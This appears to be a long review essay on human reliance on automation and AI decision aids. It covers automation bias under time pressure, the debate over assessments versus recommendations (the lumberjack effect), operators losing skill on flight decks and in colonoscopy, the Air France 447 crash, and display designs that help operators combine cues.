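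Pressure can also make people use AI advice less appropriately when time isn't short. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure relied on AI advice more, used it less appropriately and were less accurate. People under financial pressure also used advice less appropriately, even though they took 40% longer to make their first decision.

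Few of these experiments involved life-and-death decisions, even simulated ones. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with and without AI advice, within either 15 or 4 seconds. The researchers expected the shorter limit to increase over-reliance. Only the type of scenario had a reported effect on how often participants attacked. But the attack rate does not show how often participants followed wrong advice, so the experiment does not establish whether time pressure increases over-reliance.

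The participants did feel less responsible when they had AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with a 15-second deadline and 71 with a four-second one. In Skitka's flight simulation, people who felt that an aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. A lower sense of responsibility might therefore be one way deadlines lead to over-reliance, but a drop of about two points is too small to explain much of it.

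## Should automation stop at the assessment or also recommend the action?

A program that recommends an action, instead of only reporting a 6% probability that the aircraft is hostile, saves the warship's officer a step, which helps when time is short. But the best recommendation depends on both the cues and how bad each possible mistake would be.

Suppose the program recommends firing whenever the expected harm from holding fire exceeds the expected harm from firing. At posterior odds of 0.06, this happens if failing to stop an attacker is more than about 17 times as bad as shooting down an airliner (1/0.06). With the same evidence, the program would therefore recommend holding fire if its designer set the ratio at 10, and firing if the designer set it at 20. An assessment lets the officer decide how to weigh the two harms, whereas a recommendation shown on its own keeps the officer from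 seeing how the designer weighed them, or any doubt about the cues.

### Comparing assessments with recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990) ran one of the earliest comparisons, on a task much like the officer's. People identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them, with an aid that supplied either the aircraft's status or a recommendation. Wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information. In Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), airline pilots re-routed flights around bad weather. Pilots whose planning tool proposed a route straight away were more likely to accept a poor one than pilots who had to work out a route themselves.

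Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made the comparison under time pressure, in the experiment on aircraft icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the tail, can require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who confuses them may make matters worse. Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches in which ice formed. Nine had no aid, nine had an aid that identified the kind of icing, and nine had an aid that also recommended a response. According to Manzey and colleagues, pilots with either aid responded correctly considerably more often when the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than pilots without one, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response.

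Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated command-and-control task. They compared an aid that only supported the analysis of information with three that supported the decision to different degrees. All four improved performance when they were right. Wrong advice made decisions less accurate than unaided ones, and it did the most harm when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best.

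One possible reason is that working out an action makes the operator go back to the evidence. A pilot told only that the tailplane has iced up must still think about what the aircraft is doing before moving the controls, and may notice that it doesn't feel like tailplane ice. People also tend to remember what they produce themselves better than what they read, so choosing the action may give operators a better grasp of the situation.

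Recommending an action can still be worthwhile. Suppose that with only an assessment, the officer acts correctly in 95% of cases when the program is right and 50% when it is wrong, and that adding a recommendation changes these rates to 98% and 30%. The recommendation gains 3 percentage points when the program is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, so it improves the average only if the program is right more than 20/23 of the time, or about 87%. If the extra mistakes are also more serious than the ones it prevents, the program has to be even more reliable. The experiments show that the loss occurs, but a designer needs figures for the actual task to know whether it outweighs the gain.

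### The lumberjack effect

Some researchers claim more broadly that each increase in the degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the harder they fall. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by three of them and another colleague.

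Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked them by an outcome such as accuracy, giving conditions the same rank if they did not differ significantly. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings that is +1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. They then averaged the results.

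| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average correlation | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

*Return-to-manual performance* is how well operators do a task after the automation doing it fails. The table supports the lumberjack effect, but the evidence is much stronger for the benefit than for the costs. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would double them, and only the improvement in routine performance would then pass the usual 0.05 threshold.

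The correlations also do not measure effect size. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference counts as +1 or −1, whether it is a tenth of a second or a minute. A real difference that the experiment was too small to detect counts as 0. The figure for situation awareness combines direct tests of what operators knew with errors such as following wrong advice, which the researchers took as a sign that operators had lost track of the situation.

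The most influential result came from six experiments that compared support for analysing information with support for selecting or carrying out actions. The reported correlations were +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with return-to-manual performance. The researchers concluded that the danger rises most when automation begins to choose the action. Based on this result, slides from a 2021 National Academies presentation advise designers to support diagnosis and assessment rather than decision making, but add that doing so also reduces the benefits of automation.

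However, the −0.90 correlation comes from only two of the six experiments, both by Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, because only those two measured return-to-manual performance. The experiments on icing and on command and control did not contribute to it, because they tested wrong advice rather than a complete breakdown. They are better evidence for stopping at the assessment than the correlation is.

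### Losing the aid after relying on it

One of the two Berlin experiments used a space capsule's life-support system. Its details do not suggest that the danger begins when an aid goes from assessing a fault to recommending an action. The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the blocks between, three of the four groups had an aid. One group's aid only diagnosed the fault, another's also listed actions, and the third's also carried them out.

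In the last block, students who had used either of the first two aids kept the oxygen level in range considerably better than at the start. Those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than at the start. The individual correlation for this experiment, −0.82, is what the ranking method gives when the first two aids tie and the third does worse. The decline appeared when the machine carried out the actions, with no sign of it when the machine only recommended them.

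Even that drawback was modest, and it appeared in control of the oxygen level but not in how often or how fast students found the right diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues tested for it by pooling the two less automated groups and comparing them with the third, and they describe the evidence as weak.

The recommendation brought little benefit either. Students with only a diagnosis took 28.3 seconds on average to send the correct repair order, and those who also had a list of actions took 28.5. The oxygen level was out of range for 143 seconds with the diagnosis alone and 138 seconds with the list added. When the aid carried out the actions, the repair order took 20.9 seconds and oxygen was out of range for 103 seconds. The students had learned how to manage each fault in a session of several hours, so they probably knew what to do once they had the diagnosis. A recommendation might help more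 when the response is unfamiliar or difficult to work out.

Near the end of the fourth block, all three aids misdiagnosed a fault. Six of the 14 students with the first aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did seven with the second and five with the third. Only one of the 14 students working by hand got that fault wrong. The differences between the aids are far too small to rank them, but the results don't support the idea that operators avoid automation bias when an aid stops at a diagnosis.

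Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Skipped checks, the main problem in Bahner's experiment, therefore cannot explain most of these errors.

This result is hard to reconcile with the icing and command-and-control experiments, in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong assessments. One difference is that the life-support students could look up the readings before they acted, while pilots on an approach had little time to do so. A recommendation may be more dangerous when operators have no time to check the diagnosis behind it. But a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected in groups of 14, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

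A more automated aid can also make people more careful. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, one aid recommended actions and another carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People who had used the second aid did better when it broke down, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues warn that practice and differences in time pressure make this result hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that the effect of the degree of automation depends partly on how operators use their time.

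Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested a much larger group of 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. The students had to prevent aircraft from coming too close to each other. For half of them, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft to a higher altitude. Both systems dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

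When the automation missed a conflict, students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it (0.46 standard deviations), but they did not resolve significantly fewer of these conflicts. A 12-second delay may matter little to a controller if the aircraft are still minutes apart, but it is longer than the warship officer would have to respond if the aircraft were ten seconds away.

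The less automated system had drawbacks too. Students who used it raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely, and they reported a slightly higher workload, though that difference was not significant. With both systems, for each point that a student's workload rating rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. Leaving more of the work to operators keeps them involved, but if it overloads them, they could become less likely to correct the automation's mistakes.

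This experiment does not isolate the effect of recommending an action, because it compared highlighting with a system that acted. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) does not isolate that effect either. In that study, pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target and they released the weapon than when the automation did everything. Both results favour keeping the operator involved in the action, but they provide little evidence about whether the machine should suggest it.

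### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and most of the others used students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have argued for years that such results may not carry over to complex workplaces. In their 2018 article *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether the existing data could support design decisions in such workplaces at all.

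*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews carried out procedures by hand and with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the system could not continue to the next step. The crew had to notice the problem and close another valve to stop the leak. A later disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the plant depend on the relief system again, so the same fault kept returning.

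The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Neither their workload nor their handling of the fault changed significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the valve broke, but the procedure system did not give wrong instructions or stop working unexpectedly. A more automated system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that would not show how the crew would cope if the system itself misled them. The objection seems right, but operators also need to handle plant faults that their automation cannot resolve, so the study still tested something that matters in practice. Some supporters of the lumberjack effect accept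 that such a fault is representative of many automation failures.

The measure of situation awareness is also open to doubt. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings also came at the end, so they could reflect what operators had worked out by then rather than what they understood when the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, that nobody has properly validated a measure of situation awareness for process control, and that the meta-analysis itself relied on indirect signs of situation awareness. The last criticism is fair, but it does not make their own measure any better. The improvement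 they found is therefore weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than it first appears.

With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore added data from two more scenarios in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they estimated the analysis's statistical power at 94%. A large effect is therefore unlikely in this simulator, but a small one is still possible.

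The operators felt that higher degrees of automation left them more out of touch with the process. Wickens and colleagues argue that this supports the lumberjack effect and deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews may simply have been unused to the new system or have disliked it. Performance is the better guide to whether the crews coped with this fault. But experienced operators may sense that they have less margin for a harder fault, so their unease is a reason to test the system further.

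The remaining objection is that the study did not measure routine performance. It therefore cannot show whether the drawback of more automation came with the expected benefit, which a trade-off requires.

Other studies of realistic work have had mixed results. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. Operators performed well with the more automated procedures and reported less mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, found that performance in a complex control task was most consistent at the highest level of automation, and that workload was lowest there even during disruptions. In a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, 20 experienced air traffic controllers detected conflicts better with a reliable aid than without one. They tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than without one, but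 that difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

Supporters of the lumberjack effect also point to accidents. In 2019, Gawron reviewed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In about 58% of them, the crew had lost track of what was happening. These cases show that the problem also occurs outside laboratories. However, the review covered only cases in which something went wrong with automation, so it cannot show how often crews coped or whether a lower degree of automation would have helped.

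So far, supporters of the trade-off have shown that it occurs in laboratories when the automation itself fails, although its size is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that it need not appear when trained crews face a plant fault that their procedure system cannot resolve. An experiment in which licensed crews received wrong instructions from procedure systems with different degrees of automation would settle more of the dispute.

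### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the stuck valve grew into a wider debate in 2024. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about how people respond to it. They distinguish three kinds of failure that involve the automation itself or its design:

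- In an *elementary* failure, part of the automation stops working, for example because it loses power or contains a programming error.
- In a *systemic* failure, the automation may work as designed but fail because of something connected to it, such as a faulty sensor.
- In an *interaction breakdown*, the design does not suit the people who use it, for example because the automation changes mode without making this clear.

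On the warship, the program might crash and leave the officer with no assessment. It might calculate correctly from a transponder code that belongs to another aircraft. Or it might still be using settings for a quiet stretch of ocean after the ship has moved close to an airport. An experiment on one of these failures may not predict what happens in the others, because the officer knows the program has failed after a crash, while in the other two cases the screen looks normal even though the answer is wrong.

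Experimenters have covered this range poorly. Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures used in research on automated driving and found only two studies with systemic ones. Experiments also tend to present several failures at random within an hour or two, whereas real failures are rare and often have a recognisable cause, such as bad weather or a particular piece of equipment. Participants in such experiments can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect a failure. Professionals can often learn this, which may be one reason they cope better in some realistic studies.

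Others doubt that the categories are the right ones. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a complementary classification. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sees limits to the concept of automation failure as researchers define the system more broadly. If the system includes training, staffing and management, almost any accident can count as a failure of the automation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on the display, which should show what the automation is doing both when it fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident.

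A more basic criticism is that nobody has yet shown operators respond differently to the different kinds of failure, so the classification is a useful list of situations to test rather than an explanation of the conflicting results. It does clarify what an assessment can offer that a recommendation cannot. If the program crashes, the officer has to classify the aircraft alone with either kind of aid. But if the program has used another aircraft's transponder code, an officer who sees the assessment beside its cues could notice that the code does not fit the other cues, which would be impossible with only a recommendation to hold fire.

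## Do operators lose the skill to work without the automation?

If the warship's program crashes, the officer has to classify the next aircraft alone, perhaps for the first time in years. The officer may still be able to weigh the cues but be unsure what has been happening on the screen, which a few minutes of catching up would fix. An officer who has lost the skill would misjudge the aircraft even with plenty of time. Laboratory experiments on return-to-manual performance usually last a few hours, so they mostly show the effects of losing track of the situation. Evidence of lost skill has to come from people who have worked with automation for months or years.

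### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks, makes the classic argument that automation causes both problems. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. These cases are rare and hard, and operators no longer do the easy work that would have kept them in practice.

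An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that years of watching the automation can turn the expert back into a novice. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

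Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never acquire that knowledge.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. When an alarm suddenly calls an operator to a plant that has been running automatically, the operator has to act without it. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

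The claim that operators lose the skill to work without automation rests mainly on how memory and skill work, and there are few measurements of it. How much the loss matters in a given job depends on how fast that job's skills fade.

### Which flying skills fade

Some skills last much longer than others. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, pilots learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

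Airline pilots still fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether this weakens pilots' manual skills. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with various automated systems switched off.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. On arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot and 15% to 23% of the time by hand, but the difference was not significant. They did worse during the busy phase of breaking off a landing and climbing away, when they made speed errors 38% of the time in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

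Pilots had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight. The researchers switched off the computer that normally handles navigation. Separately, they introduced instrument faults and disabled the system that would have reported them.

| Task | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
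| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Check a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 |
| Diagnose a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation without any of the errors the researchers recorded. Most could still work the equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

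The altimeter fault shows why this kind of loss matters most for combining cues. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, and other altimeters in the cockpit were correct, yet 12 of the 16 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Skill at flying by hand does little to help a pilot who is following the wrong cue. Likewise, an officer on the warship might still read every cue correctly but forget how much more weight to give a civil transponder code than an airliner's speed.

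Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the results don't show whether the pilots had forgotten skills or never mastered them. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. While the pilots flew, an experimenter asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing. That may be right, but people whose minds wander may also fly worse for reasons unrelated to lost skill.

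Hand-flying skill also erodes when pilots rarely use it. In a 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues, airline pilots' hand-flying performance depended on how much they had flown by hand recently. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots from the radio beam that guides an aircraft to the runway. Recent practice predicted accuracy much better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study compared different pilots instead of following the same ones over time, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed, but lack of practice is a likely cause.

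### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In the previous six months, its three pilots had together flown 918 hours and made 43 landings, about one every 21 flight hours.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, and the captain was resting. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the displayed speeds became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

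The false speeds lasted about a minute at most during this first phase, and the crew had other cues throughout.

| Cue | What it indicated | What made it hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Nose angle | Far too high for cruising flight | The pilot was busy keeping the wings level |
| Altitude | A rapid climb, then a rapid fall | The crew had begun to distrust the instruments |
| Stall warning | The aircraft was stalling or about to | It had sounded briefly earlier and may have seemed false |
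| Shaking | A stall | Pilots had learned to associate it with excessive speed as well |
| Guidance bars | Nothing reliable | They vanished, came back and at times advised raising the nose |

The stall warning became misleading. The computers treated the data behind it as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the stall was at its worst. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

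The crew had little time. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and within a minute of the disconnection the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly normally. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, and the investigators judged that by then it was almost certainly too late to recover.

The investigators found it fairly easy to understand the initial pull on the controls as a startled reaction, but not why the pilot kept pulling. The display contributed throughout, because it showed no message that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds and no direct reading of the angle between the wings and the airflow.

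Skill mattered too, but the report gives more evidence of skills the co-pilots had never learned than of skills they had lost. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They had done their stall exercises at low altitude, early in their Airbus training. Both had practised dealing with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year, but without the many messages they faced that night, and they did not connect the two situations.

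Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings in cruise also failed to apply the emergency manoeuvre, and many doubted the stall warning, but they stayed close to their flight path. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, 15 of the 16 pilots followed a false airspeed reading until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. So the crew of Air France 447 were not unusual in misreading the situation. The climb set their flight apart, and we can't tell how much extra practice at flying by hand would have helped to prevent it.

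### Does AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

A study of colonoscopy tests this more directly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

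The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an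 examination. Detection in the first period may also have been unusually high by chance, since it fell most at the centres where it had been highest.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using it in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so the rate should have risen at least somewhat. Either the doctors had lost a great deal of skill very quickly or the patients had changed.

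A rapid loss of skill is hard to believe in any case. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and the researchers argue that such people's skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change in attention, which might recover much faster than lost skill.

Later studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

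| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, after adjusting for differences between patients where needed. The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on but left no clear lasting gain or loss. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study also did not count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones less attentive doctors miss.

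Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland came from working with AI on other days and would fade once the AI was gone. But that doesn't fit well with a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which AI was available in half the examination rooms for three years and detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors may have improved with experience over those years, though, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

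A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no direct evidence of medical deskilling except the Polish study, which it called an early signal. Given the Norwegian and Okumura results, the case that AI makes experienced doctors lose skill at colonoscopy is weak. It remains plausible that doctors pay less attention on days without AI. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then having all of them work without it.

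### Keeping the skill

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a plant generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

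The pilot studies support practice, provided it exercises the skill in question. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Only two practised with both off. Following the display exercises the hands but spares the pilot much of the thinking. Casner's team recommends more frequent practice of navigation and diagnosis, possibly on computer-based simulators. *Flying the Needles* recommends training aimed at manual skills, or having long-haul pilots fly short routes more often. Neither study tested its recommendations.

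Rehearsing familiar faults may not be enough. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than other pilots when Casner's team introduced such faults. The Air France 447 investigators found that crews more or less expected the scenarios in their simulator exercises, so the exercises could not prepare them for surprise. Varied and unannounced faults should work better. Experiencing an aid's failures in training helps people catch later failures of the same kind.

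Rules on recent experience apply to pilots who have stopped flying, but don't address those who fly every week and leave the work to the autopilot. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot in the United States who has not flown for almost two years may still fly in clear weather without passengers, while the limit for flying on instruments is six months. One of the co-pilots of Air France 447 had flown the outward journey to Rio partly to meet a requirement for recent experience, which kept a licence valid but gave no practice in hand-flying at 35,000 feet.

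Safety bodies continue to recommend manual practice. In November 2026 the US General Aviation Joint Safety Committee warned private and other non-airline pilots that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports about 40 such accidents in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal. The committee advises pilots to fly by hand regularly and know how to disconnect the autopilot quickly. It also warns that an autopilot can hide a developing problem, such as ice or a fuel imbalance, by compensating for it.

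The advice is sensible, but the published figures do not show how many of these accidents came from lost skill. In a sample of 41 accidents, 11 involved pilots who kept flying by sight into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 were fatal. Six of those pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. Some of them may have been out of practice, but the decision to continue was a separate mistake.

Medicine has even less guidance on how to address deskilling. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American in 2026 that there is no established solution.

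### When a skill is not worth keeping

Practice takes time and money, and some skills are no longer worth it. As a rough rule, practice pays if

n × g × L > c

where n is how many times a year the operator will have to do the task unaided, g is how much practice raises the chance of success, L is the loss from a failure and c is the yearly cost of practice.

Suppose the warship's program crashes during a doubtful approach once in ten years, and 40 hours of practice a year raise the officer's unaided accuracy from 70% to 85%. Practice then prevents 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 errors a year, so preventing one error takes about 2,700 hours. That seems worthwhile to avoid shooting down an airliner, but not to avoid ordering too much stock. If a second, independent program could take over in nine out of ten crashes, preventing one error through practice would take about 27,000 hours, and the navy might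 do better to spend the money on the backup instead.

Skill is also of little use when the operator could not apply it in time, or when the process can stop safely by itself. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut down safely in flight, so the case for keeping its pilots in practice is much stronger.

Practising without AI on real cases can harm patients. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in about 3 fewer patients per hundred without AI than with it. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, doctors who switch the AI off to stay in practice will miss growths that it would have found. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid that risk, though it might not exercise the same skill.

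The formula undervalues skills that operators also need while the automation is working. An airline could reasonably stop training pilots to navigate by radio beacons alone, because they may never have to do it again. But pilots who can still work out where the aircraft should be, and who check one instrument against another, can notice when the computer is wrong.

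## Which displays help operators combine cues themselves?

Operators can more easily check one instrument against another when the two are side by side. Some displays also draw several cues so that operators can see how they fit together. These displays do part of the combining, but the operator still makes the judgement.

### Arranging cues by how operators use them

Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell set out the basic rule in 1995 and called it the *proximity compatibility principle*. If people have to combine several pieces of information, the display should group them visually, for example by placing them side by side, giving them the same colour or making them parts of one object. A value that people have to read precisely on its own should be kept separate. A nurse who suspects internal bleeding needs to see blood pressure and heart rate together, but one clear number is enough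 for an hourly blood pressure record.

Values drawn as one object can also form a shape with its own meaning. Suppose a monitor draws a patient's breathing as a rectangle, with the number of breaths per minute as its width and the volume of each breath as its height. The area is the amount of air the patient breathes per minute. Twelve breaths of 0.5 litres and twenty breaths of 0.3 litres both come to 6 litres, but the second rectangle is wider and flatter, so staff can see that the breathing has become fast and shallow.

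The same idea could help the officer with the approaching aircraft. Likelihood ratios multiply, and few people can multiply six numbers in their heads within seconds. On a logarithmic scale, though, multiplying becomes adding lengths. Let one unit of length stand for a doubling or halving of the odds that the aircraft is hostile:

| Evidence | Ratio | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft are rare | 1/20 | 4.3 units towards "not hostile" |
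| Civil transponder code | 1/10 | 3.3 units towards "not hostile" |
| Speed of an airliner | 1/2 | 1 unit towards "not hostile" |
| Descending towards the ship | 4 | 2 units towards "hostile" |
| No reply to radio calls | 3 | 1.6 units towards "hostile" |
| Outside the corridor | 2 | 1 unit towards "hostile" |

The bars for "not hostile" have a total length of 8.6 units, and those for "hostile" total 4.6. An officer who has reason to distrust the transponder code can ignore its bar and see that the two sides are then nearly equal, at 5.3 and 4.6. An officer shown only the 6% figure could not do this. But the bars, like the calculation, are misleading if the ratios are wrong or the cues overlap.

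### Drawing the laws of the process

*Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in the early 1990s, applies this approach to whole systems. The designer first works out the system's purpose, the physical laws that govern it and the equipment that does the work, then decides what to put on the screen. The graphics should let operators see as much as possible directly. According to *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, the aim is to avoid requiring a higher level of thinking than the task inherently demands.

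Suppose 60 litres flow into a water tank every second and 50 flow out. The tank should gain 10 litres a second, but the level gauge shows that it is losing 5. Fifteen litres a second are unaccounted for, so either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. On a conventional panel, all three readings could be within their normal ranges, so no alarm would sound. To notice the problem, the operator would have to subtract one flow from the other and compare the result with the trend in the level.

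An ecological display could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. The slope of the line shows whether the level should be rising or falling, and an arrow beside it shows how the level is actually moving. If the two don't match, the operator can see that something is wrong before knowing what it is. A simulated plant interface in *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* similarly uses gauges and bars to compare the supply of cooling water with the demand.

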